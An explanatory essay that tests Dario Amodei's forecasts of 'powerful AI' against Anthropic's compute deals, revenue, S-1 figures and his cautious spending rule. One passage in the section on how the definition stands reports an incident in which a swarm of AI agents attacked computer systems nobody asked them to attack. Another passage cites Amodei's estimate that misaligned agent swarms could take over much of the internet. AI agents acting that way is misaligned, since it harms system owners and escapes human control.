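# Dario Amodei's AGI forecasts and Anthropic's spending on compute

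## What Amodei has forecast, and how spending could test it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Since October 2024 he has argued that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive within a few years. Over the same period Anthropic has had to decide how much compute to buy, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train AI models and run them for customers. A buyer usually has to order compute a year or two before using it.

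If a chief executive expects AI of enormous value within about two years, his company's purchases should reflect that. Yet Amodei has often talked like a cautious buyer. In a December 2025 remark that Fortune (2026) reprinted, he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. Two months later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that anyone who really expected such AI would want as big a data centre as he could get (the full exchange is in Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Anthropic's purchases then grew, and by late October 2026 it had signed for roughly $800 billion of compute, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Whether the caution or the growth reveals what Amodei believes depends on exactly what he forecast and on what someone with other beliefs would have bought.

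### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people across the board) and writes "powerful AI" instead. He defined it in the October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and repeated the definition in January 2026. As Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets it out, such a system has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
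- It has every interface open to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet) and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
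- The resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That standard is high enough that an AI could take over most programming without meeting it.

In a passage of his 2024 essay that the website Brothers Judd reposted, Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that it could also take much longer. He then set aside the question of timing and wrote about the five to ten years after its arrival.

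### The forecasts in date order

Within months, Anthropic stated the forecast more confidently. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, the company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this to Amodei's essay, where he had written "could". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that "expect" suggests a probability above one half, while "could" fits something nearer a quarter. Redwood took about 50% as a fair reading of the company's view. The post's author put the real chance at about 6%, mainly because the length of software tasks that AI could complete was growing too slowly for powerful AI to arrive by then.

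In early 2025, Amodei also made shorter-term forecasts about code. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September of that year, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that the 90% forecast had failed, though it called the situation complicated. Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at many of its customers. Part of the dispute is over whose code counts. Both sides also consider lines of code a poor measure. In February 2026, Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, far less than the share of lines written by AI would suggest.

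In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and could also be "considerably further out". Later in the essay he gave the 1–2 year timeline "a decent chance" and arrival within the next few years "a very strong chance". Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, so testing that prediction would not test what he wrote. In the February interview, Amodei himself overstated the forecast in his 2024 essay, recalling that it said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", before calling it a hunch that might be off by a year or two.

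Amodei gave his most explicit probabilities in the interview with Patel. He was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years, and at another point he said 95% or 99%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to two years, maybe one to three. The test is therefore whether Anthropic's accounts show spending that fits roughly an even chance of powerful AI by early 2029 and near certainty by the mid-2030s.

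He also separated coding from work whose results are hard to check. Models now do much of their training on tasks that can be scored. A computer can score a program by running it, but nobody can quickly score a plan for a mission to Mars, a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or a novel. Amodei expected AI to do a software engineer's coding from end to end within one or two years. About half of his 10% doubt over the ten-year forecast concerned the tasks that are hard to check, and the other half covered disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan. Patel objected that the distinction would hardly matter if skills carried over from one kind of task to the other. Amodei answered that they already did to a good degree, and that in the bad case they would carry over only partly. Even then, a company that sells coding tools could earn a great deal from AI that never met the definition.

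In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI as developers add compute) held "for only a year or two longer". Counting from when each forecast was made, January's pointed to 2027 or early 2028, and June's to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The predicted dates had moved later while the wording grew more confident. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, but a forecast that always lies a year or two ahead never reaches a date when it can be checked. Redwood proposed a more useful deadline, under which the forecast of early 2027 has failed if AI plainly cannot automate AI research, or most other remote work, by the start of July 2027.

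By the autumn, Amodei was writing more about the speed of AI progress than about dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. The essay's "6–12 months" is his estimate of when a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. Its "extra year or two", also quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), is the delay he hopes a slowdown would bring. Neither is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If the slowdown happens, powerful AI could arrive later than he forecast even if he judged the technology correctly.

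### How the definition stands in December 2026

AI systems now meet part of Amodei's definition. In January he wrote only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They also build large, difficult programs. Readers will keep disagreeing about whether they write extremely good novels, because that is a matter of taste.

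AI has only partly shown that it can do the long tasks Amodei has forecast. In January he cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results don't show that AI can work unsupervised for weeks across most professions, or beat the best humans at everything a person can do through a screen.

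An earlier outside assessment, Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, listed superhuman intelligence, long autonomous work and the coordination of many copies as significant obstacles. It is now out of date on at least the last of these. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, according to Amodei. This was not the kind of coordination he had hoped for. Speed and scale depend on the task and on how many chips a developer can spare.

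The definition as a whole remains unmet. In February Amodei told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. In November he described AI as surpassing humans "in domain after domain" (Amodei 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which describes a process still under way. AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, but people still direct it. In Redwood's sketch of a path to powerful AI by March 2027, AI would be fully automating research engineering by now.

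### Commitments, run rate and revenue

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute in future years, and the buyer often has to pay even if the capacity sits idle. Headline figures for commitments are therefore totals over several years, so $100 billion over five years comes to $20 billion a year if the payments are even. Totals also vary with the accounting. Before Anthropic published its figures, the investment site Augment noted in *Anthropic's S-1* that these obligations may appear in a company's accounts as leases, purchase commitments or contingencies. Anthropic published the figures on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

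Income figures need similar care because they may be either recognised revenue or a run rate. Recognised revenue is what a company books in a period under accounting rules. A run rate scales the latest month or quarter up to a year, so at a fast-growing company it is far higher than recognised revenue. Anthropic's run rate passed $50 billion on the day in June 2026 when it filed a confidential draft of its S-1, while its projected revenue for the whole second quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Four such quarters would total $43.6 billion.

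The gap can be much wider over a full year. Suppose a company's run rate grows at a steady percentage rate from $1 billion in January to $10 billion in December, about the pace Amodei described for Anthropic in 2025. Its revenue for the year is only (10 − 1)/ln 10, or about $3.9 billion. A compute bill therefore looks about two and a half times more affordable when compared with the December run rate than with the year's revenue.

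### What spending can reveal about belief

Spending is evidence of a belief only so far as someone without the belief would have spent differently. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the purchase = odds before × P(purchase if they believe) / P(purchase if they do not)

Suppose an observer starts at even odds that Anthropic's leaders believe the forecast, and the company then signs a very large contract. If believers would sign it 80% of the time and sceptics 20%, the ratio of those probabilities is four, and the observer's confidence rises from 50% to 80%. If customers are already asking for more than the company can serve, sceptics would often sign too, say 64% of the time. The ratio then drops to 1.25, and the same contract raises the observer's confidence only to about 56%.

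Restraint works the same way. With the first set of numbers, declining the contract would cut the observer's confidence to 20%. But if believers would also decline it six times in ten, for fear of going bankrupt before the revenue arrives, confidence falls only to 43%. (Amodei argues that a believer should hold back for just this reason.)

These percentages are invented, and the real ratio is probably modest, because the two camps' views are closer than their labels make them sound. Amodei has given roughly even odds for the next one to three years. Redwood's author gave 6% for early 2027 but still thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years, and a sceptic with that view would also buy many chips.

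Access to capital is one of four other influences on spending that make it harder to infer Anthropic's beliefs from its purchases. Fortune reported that investors valued the company at $183 billion in December 2025, and The Next Web reported a valuation of $965 billion by June 2026. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion. A company that suddenly has money can buy what it already wanted, so a jump in purchases doesn't necessarily reflect a change in its beliefs. The investors' willingness to pay is also evidence, but of their own beliefs.

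Current demand is probably the most serious confounder, because the chips that might one day run a "country of geniuses" also serve today's customers. Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune. Someone who expected AI to stall the following year might still sign a short lease to serve those customers. A long contract for far more capacity than those customers need would be stronger evidence of belief in the forecasts.

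Chip supply limits how much compute even the most convinced buyer can get. Amodei told Patel that the whole industry was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, with each gigawatt costing $10–15 billion a year. He guessed that the additions would roughly triple each year. An order for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 was impossible because nobody could produce that much. A company can therefore buy little because supply is short, and one that rushes to buy a lot may be trying to secure supply before its rivals do.

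Safety motives are harder to interpret because they could push spending either way. A leader who expects powerful AI soon and fears it might buy less compute, and in September Amodei called the technology's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). But he also believes that Anthropic's example makes the whole industry safer and has more influence when the company leads, which is a reason to buy more. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, which would make fear of the technology a weak explanation for any purchase the company chose not to make.

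## The 2025 deals and the business behind them

In 2025 Anthropic earned most of its money by charging companies for their use of Claude. Usage-priced sales came to about $3.8 billion, or 83% of revenue, according to the S-1 figures in Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). A customer connects its own software to Claude through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. By October 2025 Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. The number of large accounts, those on pace to spend over $100,000 a year, had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*.

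Coding was the leading use. Claude Code, a tool for programmers that Anthropic released in February 2025, can read a company's code, change files, run commands and keep working until it finishes a task. This consumes far more text than answering a question in a chat window, and under usage pricing Anthropic earns money from every step. Other firms built coding products on Claude. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) cites Figma, whose Figma Make turns typed instructions into working prototypes, and Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor relied so heavily on Claude that Anysphere partly blamed Anthropic when raising its own prices.

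Kahn also reports the API revenue figures that the companies gave investors in the summer of 2025, which were $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's figure must have been a run rate or a forecast, because the company booked only $1.16 billion from all its products in the first half of that year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

### Why sell to companies

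When subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, heavier use raises the company's costs but not its income. Anthropic faced this problem in mid-2025, when it cut the number of requests subscribers could make on a given plan. With usage pricing, income rises with costs. Companies also build Claude into their products and routines, which makes switching inconvenient, and in 2025 most of them would pay extra for a slight gain in accuracy. Anthropic forecast to investors that it would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

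Amodei explains the choice mainly by incentives. He told Kahn that consumer businesses tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards them for making products addictive. Business customers want trust and reliability, so work on safety helps to sell the product. He also said that the founders started with no idea how Anthropic would make money.

The argument about profit is better than the argument about steadiness. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic has itself gained from how easily business customers can move. Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office software, then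 switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations because it found Claude better at them. A better or cheaper rival could take that work from Anthropic. Compute contracts are much harder to leave, and in the autumn of 2025 Anthropic announced three large ones in less than four weeks.

### Google: up to one million chips

On 23 October 2025 Anthropic announced that it planned to expand its use of Google's cloud to include up to one million TPUs (Google's own AI chips, an alternative to Nvidia's). It valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) gave the same terms in its release, with the usual legal warning that the plans might not happen.

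In this kind of cloud deal, the customer rents hardware from the provider. Newsio's *Google and Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars* (2025) cites industry estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion to build, including roughly $35 billion for chips. Amodei puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion, so "tens of billions" would cover a few years of use.

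"Up to" one million chips is a maximum. Neither company published a minimum or a duration at the time, so the announcement left out the most important term, which is how many chips Anthropic had to pay for. If demand had failed, Anthropic would have lost money on whatever minimum it had accepted. Google would have been left with the rest, though it could have used idle TPUs for its own products or rented them to someone else. The announcement alone is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's appetite for risk than the one million figure suggests.

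### Fluidstack: $50 billion of data centres

On 12 November Anthropic announced "a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure". Custom data centres in Texas and New York would open through 2026, with more sites to follow. The builder was Fluidstack, a young company that sets up computing infrastructure for AI developers and called the project a $50 billion deal with Anthropic (Fluidstack, 2025). This was the first big build-out Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud partner, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025).

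Despite the word "investment", neither company said that Anthropic would put up the money and own the buildings, and Anthropic's later accounts suggest that it did not. In the first half of 2026, when the sites were supposed to be opening, it spent $482 million on property and equipment of all kinds, about 1% of $50 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that across Anthropic's sites, landlords, developers, chip lessors and cloud providers pay for the buildings, power connections and hardware. They can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. The S-1 names Fluidstack as a provider of data-centre development and operations.

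A tenant in that position owes the rent even if it loses all its own customers. If Anthropic could no longer pay, the loss would pass to the owners and their lenders. Fluidstack could not have absorbed much of it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (2025) cites reports that the company had raised about $25 million and arranged a credit line of more than $10 billion. The announced $50 billion is not qualified by "up to", but it is a round total without a payment schedule, and it covers sites that the companies had not yet named.

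### Microsoft and Nvidia: $30 billion of cloud capacity

Six days later Anthropic (2025) announced that it had committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, running on Nvidia chips, and would contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. In the same announcement, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Microsoft published the same terms.

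In this deal, the $30 billion is a commitment, while the figures for the extra gigawatt and both investments are upper limits. Microsoft supplies the data centres, using its own equipment or chips it rents from others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the contract's later terms, which appear in the amended S-1 of November 2026. Anthropic must pay at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033, even if weak demand leaves the capacity unused. It can cancel only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver, so Microsoft bears the risk of building late.

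The contract runs to 2033, but its minimum averages about $6.7 billion a year, less than Anthropic's total compute bill of $7.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic could have signed it without believing Amodei's forecast, expecting only that existing customers would stay. The company also emphasized demand when it publicly explained its purchases. It wrote that the scale of the Fluidstack project was necessary to serve hundreds of thousands of businesses and to keep its research at the frontier. In the same announcement, Amodei said that AI able to speed up scientific discovery was getting closer, which is nearer to his forecast but has no date attached.

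### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. The November deal is a clear example because Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to provide it. Microsoft's investment can return to it more directly, when Anthropic pays for Azure. If both companies invested the maximum, their $15 billion would equal half of the $30 billion Anthropic had promised to spend.

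Critics object that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. Microsoft can report a large order from Anthropic, even though its own money and Nvidia's may help pay for it. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose both a customer and the value of its Anthropic shares. The supplier may also have too much influence. Anthropic conceded in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) examines the overlap between the companies Anthropic pays and those that finance it. By 2026, some suppliers were also lending to Anthropic or buying its shares on terms that depended on chip deliveries and revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic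 IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The usual defence is that a fast-growing company has to reserve capacity before it has the revenue to pay for it, while a chip maker or cloud provider has cash and wants the sale. The investor receives shares and can lose its money, so the investment isn't a disguised discount. This defence is consistent with what Amodei told Kahn in December 2025, two weeks after the Microsoft deal, when he complained that some rivals were trying to buy so many data centres that they would "over-leverage" themselves. He was objecting to how much a company owes, and that objection would apply whoever supplied the money.

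Both sides have a point, but the critics' point matters more for judging beliefs. A company that buys compute partly with its supplier's money risks less of its own, and the supplier gains from the sale even if powerful AI never arrives. The arrangement would eventually be sound if outside customers paid Anthropic enough to cover its bills, but in 2025 they didn't.

### The deals against the accounts

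Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to the S-1 figures that Huxiu reports. Compute and infrastructure, not counting staff pay, cost $7.326 billion in 2025, or 160% of revenue, down from 1,056% in 2023. The ratio also fell during 2025. In the first half, Anthropic spent about $2.33 billion on compute against $1.16 billion of revenue, or roughly 200%. Subtracting those sums from the full-year totals leaves about $4.99 billion against $3.42 billion for the second half, or 146%.

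These accounts look quite different from Amodei's figure of $9–10 billion for 2025 because his is the run rate at the end of the year. The Next Web puts the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026. Steady growth in the run rate from $1 billion to $10 billion would have produced $3.9 billion in revenue over the year. Anthropic booked somewhat more than that, partly because its growth came early. Its July run rate was above the $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion that steady growth would have given.

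Amodei's claim of roughly tenfold yearly growth matches Anthropic's booked revenue, which rose about 9-fold in 2024 and 12-fold in 2025. The 2025 compute bill was only about 77% of the $9.5 billion revenue run rate. A lender might reasonably use the run rate to judge whether Anthropic can pay next year's bills, but using it to judge whether customers paid for 2025's compute leads to the wrong conclusion.

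The three deals were enormous by either measure. If "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, they came to $100 billion or more, about 22 times the revenue of 2025. The obligations in the accounts were of a similar size. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub, which warns that the filing's measures overlap and can't simply be added. (Forlini dates $417 billion of deals to 31 December 2025, which cannot be squared with these totals.)

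Spread evenly over five years, $100 billion would be $20 billion a year. That is more than four times what Anthropic earned in 2025, but less than the $26 billion it told investors in August it might bring in during 2026. So by signing the deals, Anthropic was betting that its revenue would double several more times. That growth would not necessarily require powerful AI, since coding tools that kept improving might have produced it.

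Anthropic's deals were therefore too large, both in absolute terms and relative to its revenue, to count as "restraint." Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised, but other companies were paying up front for most of the equipment. Anthropic does look restrained compared with OpenAI, which by Kahn's count had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion by December 2025. To match Anthropic's ratio of deals to revenue, OpenAI would have needed about $46 billion of revenue that year, far more than it earned. The comparison is rough because the deals differ in length and in how firmly they bind the buyer.

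Efficiency, as well as caution, may help explain the gap. Anthropic says it trains and runs its models more efficiently than its rivals do. Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, told Kahn that the company was "a minor player, comparatively" in the amount of compute it had. If the efficiency claim is true, Anthropic could have bought less compute than OpenAI while expecting just as much from the technology.

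## Why Amodei says a believer should still limit spending

Amodei says he buys less compute than OpenAI because he finds the revenue from powerful AI harder to predict than the technology. He made this argument at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025 and again in the interview with Patel on 13 February 2026. At DealBook he said he felt "really solid" about the technology, but he worried that a company could be right about AI and still fail because it got the timing slightly wrong.

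### From order dates to a spending limit

A data centre takes one to two years to build, so at the end of 2025 Anthropic had to decide how much compute it wanted in 2027. Amodei calls the widening range of possible future revenues the "cone of uncertainty". Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that even for 2026, he didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion.

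Much of this uncertainty would remain even if powerful AI arrived on schedule, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and the economy, takes time. Amodei told Patel that the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the "country of geniuses", or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He gave the example of medicine, where an AI might invent a cure quickly, but someone must still manufacture the drug and get it through regulators. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public.

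A company that orders too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may go bankrupt. Amodei's answer is the 10th-percentile rule, under which Anthropic wants to be confident that it can pay for its compute "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. He thought this would leave the company "okay in almost all worlds". Taken literally, the rule means Anthropic accepts a one-in-ten chance that revenue will fall below the level it prepared for.

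Amodei's argument also ties compute purchases to the pessimistic end of the forecast. Two executives could disagree by years about the most likely date of powerful AI and still buy the same amount of compute, provided they agreed on how severe a bad year would be.

Amodei contrasted this policy with that of unnamed rivals. "There are some players who are YOLOing," he said (from "you only live once"). He said someone who "constitutionally wants to YOLO things or just likes big numbers" might take too much risk. He and the interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, had just discussed the spending plans of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sorkin pressed him to say whom he meant, but Amodei declined to answer.

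In February Amodei repeated the charge more narrowly. He told Patel he had the impression that some companies had "not written down the spreadsheet" and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool", and that by responsible behaviour he had not meant the absolute amount of spending. He offered no evidence for this impression, and Altman has said that OpenAI plans carefully.

### The bankruptcy arithmetic

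Amodei's example starts from a run rate of about $10 billion at the end of 2025. A company that expected tenfold growth to continue could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Over five years it would owe $5 trillion. Its fate would then depend on how closely revenue followed the trend:

| Growth | Run rate, end of 2026 | Run rate, end of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion yearly bill |
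|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Tenfold, then eightfold | $100 billion | $800 billion | 80% |
| Fivefold in both years | $50 billion | $250 billion | 25% |
| Tenfold, but starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

Amodei says the company goes bankrupt in each of the last three cases. The late case is the most instructive because the forecast comes true. The company's run rate climbs from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028, but it books only (1,000 − 100)/ln 10, or about $391 billion, in revenue over the year. That leaves it about $609 billion short, even though it is growing as it had hoped.

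The $800 billion case is less convincing. It ruins the company only because Amodei assumes it spends all its expected revenue on compute, leaving nothing for salaries or a revenue shortfall. Later in the interview he described a healthier business that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to train new models and half to serve customers, and earns $150 billion. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute. Revenue of $800 billion would cover that, but $250 billion or $100 billion would still be too little to survive. This supports his fear of being a year late, but not his suggestion that a 20% shortfall is enough to ruin the company.

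### Margins as the buffer

At DealBook, Amodei said that his margins determined how much room he had inside the cone. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers, about 67% in his $150 billion example. If *g* is the gross margin and *s* is the share of compute that serves customers, revenue covers the compute bill if it reaches (1 − *g*)/*s* of the planned level. In the example that is two-thirds, so revenue could fall one-third short of the plan and still cover the bill. At a gross margin of 50%, any shortfall would leave part of the bill uncovered.

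Anthropic's actual buffer has been a little thinner than in the example. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, against revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn. Revenue could have been about a quarter lower and still covered the compute spending. Serving customers was far more profitable than Amodei had assumed, but research took 80% of compute spending instead of the half he had assumed.

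Anthropic can also shift compute from research to customers when demand is high. Suppose that $20 billion was its 10th-percentile revenue for 2026, which Amodei didn't say, and that it bought $20 billion of compute. With the margins in his example, using half of that to serve customers would support $30 billion of sales and leave $10 billion for research. If customers wanted $50 billion's worth, Anthropic could still serve them with $16.7 billion of the compute, but only $3.3 billion would be left for research. Cautious spending would therefore slow progress on its next model before it lost Anthropic many customers. The slowdown would still be a problem, because customers will leave for a better model.

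### Is diffusion an excuse?

Patel suggested that diffusion is "cope", a comforting excuse for what the models can't yet do. He argued that firms pay something like $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring people is slow and risky. In his view, an AI worker should be easier to hire, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, share what other copies have learned, and arrive already vetted. If firms aren't rushing to hire AI workers, perhaps the models aren't good enough.

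Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code. A developer can install it almost at once. Big companies are adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new tools, but still months later than start-ups, because lawyers and security staff must approve it and executives must explain the expense to the managers below them. He thought even a "country of geniuses" might increase revenue only three- to fivefold a year, or perhaps tenfold, once sales were in the hundreds of billions.

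Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that diffusion is real, reasoning that if developers stopped making new models today, businesses would surely keep finding uses for the existing ones for years. But he did not think this justified Amodei's position as a whole. In his view, Amodei's forecasts of what AI will be able to do still imply far larger effects than Amodei predicts, and Amodei sounds more confident than Anthropic's purchases suggest.

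Patel is probably right that people blame diffusion for some of the models' failures. But the case for limiting spending depends only on a fair chance that revenue will arrive a year or two after the technology, not on a general theory of diffusion. Claude Code's slower spread through large companies makes such a delay easy to believe.

### Does the prize justify the risk?

Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. He argued that if established companies such as JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei didn't directly address the point about new companies, except to say that clinical trials would go faster but "not infinitely fast". New companies would still need customers, factories and permits, so they might shorten the delay without removing it.

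Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute for AI research would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. He believes that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute yields roughly the same improvement, however much it costs. The larger budget is 3.3 times the smaller one, so if the industry's new capacity roughly triples each year, as he estimates, the extra $700 billion buys a lead of about thirteen months.

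Patel said a thirteen-month lead would be worth having if a rival were buying a trillion dollars of compute, and Amodei answered that the rival might go bankrupt first. This is a good reply if AI progress stays steady, but it is weaker if AI speeds up AI research, as Amodei believes, because the lead could then grow.

Patel also argued that, even on Amodei's longest timeline of three years, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei answered for the whole industry, which he guessed might add 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. When Patel suggested 10 gigawatts for Anthropic by 2027 or 2028, Amodei said only that the numbers were too small.

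Patel then asked whether Anthropic was systematically underinvesting, since it had told investors it would be profitable in 2028, just when Amodei expected the geniuses to arrive. "No, no, no," Amodei said. In his account, a company makes a profit when demand exceeds its guess and a loss when demand falls short. But a company that prepares for its 10th-percentile revenue should exceed that revenue nine times out of ten. Mowshowitz seems right that the policy will usually look like underinvestment in hindsight, and that this doesn't make it a mistake at the time Anthropic has to order the compute.

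Patel concluded that Amodei was behaving like someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei rejected this and said that in his slow case, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and trillions follow by 2030. Anyone who had committed to spending $1 trillion a year on compute from the end of 2027 would run out of money before revenue caught up. His position is therefore coherent, but this argument rules out only the most extreme purchases and leaves open whether Anthropic should have bought twice as much compute as it did.

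### Who else could carry the risk?

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic may have been unable to buy more compute, because sellers might not have had it, Anthropic's credit might not have been good enough, or its investors might have refused. Anthropic clearly could not have bought as much as in Amodei's example, since at the end of 2025 nobody would have trusted a company with a run rate of about $10 billion to pay $1 trillion a year. But it might have been able to buy a few times more than it did. Suppliers were then making plans with OpenAI worth about 70 times OpenAI's run rate. Amodei did not say in either interview that a lack of money had held Anthropic back.

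Investors could carry some of the risk by supplying cash before it is needed, but Amodei replies that they want to see revenue first, and that without it a company can't raise money or sign further compute deals. By October 2026 they had seen enough revenue to invest, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. That was almost twice the $70.7 billion that *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives as due in the twelve months after 30 September. The cash would cover a bad year, but not the trillion-dollar mistake Amodei described.

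Contracts can move risk to the supplier. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Three years at the full rate would cost $45 billion, but Anthropic can leave after paying about $3.75 billion. The drawback is that SpaceX can also leave, perhaps when compute is scarce.

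Most of Anthropic's suppliers have not given it such terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion of signed Anthropic contracts, excluding data-centre leases, and classes $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable. Anthropic can partly cancel another $218 billion. Kahn reports that Anthropic has also tried to pass some risk to its customers by offering lower prices if they sign for several years with a fixed minimum.

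Anthropic could also resell capacity it didn't need. Mowshowitz notes that overbuying ruins a company only if nobody will take the compute at a good enough price. In the SpaceX deal, an AI developer rented capacity to a competitor. Resale would work well if Anthropic fell behind and its customers moved to a rival, because the rival would need more chips, but badly if businesses everywhere adopted AI a year late, because every developer would have chips to spare. Amodei fears the second case, and he has not discussed resale beyond saying that no hedge could save a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year too early.

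### OpenAI's opposite policy

OpenAI was making the bet that Amodei declined. In November 2025, Altman said it had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years and expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of the year (Malay Mail, 2025). The commitments included $300 billion with the cloud company Oracle and the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. They averaged $175 billion a year, close to the $200 billion a year that Amodei had given as an example of overextension. Another count at the time, by the investor Tunguz, put the total at $1.15 trillion.

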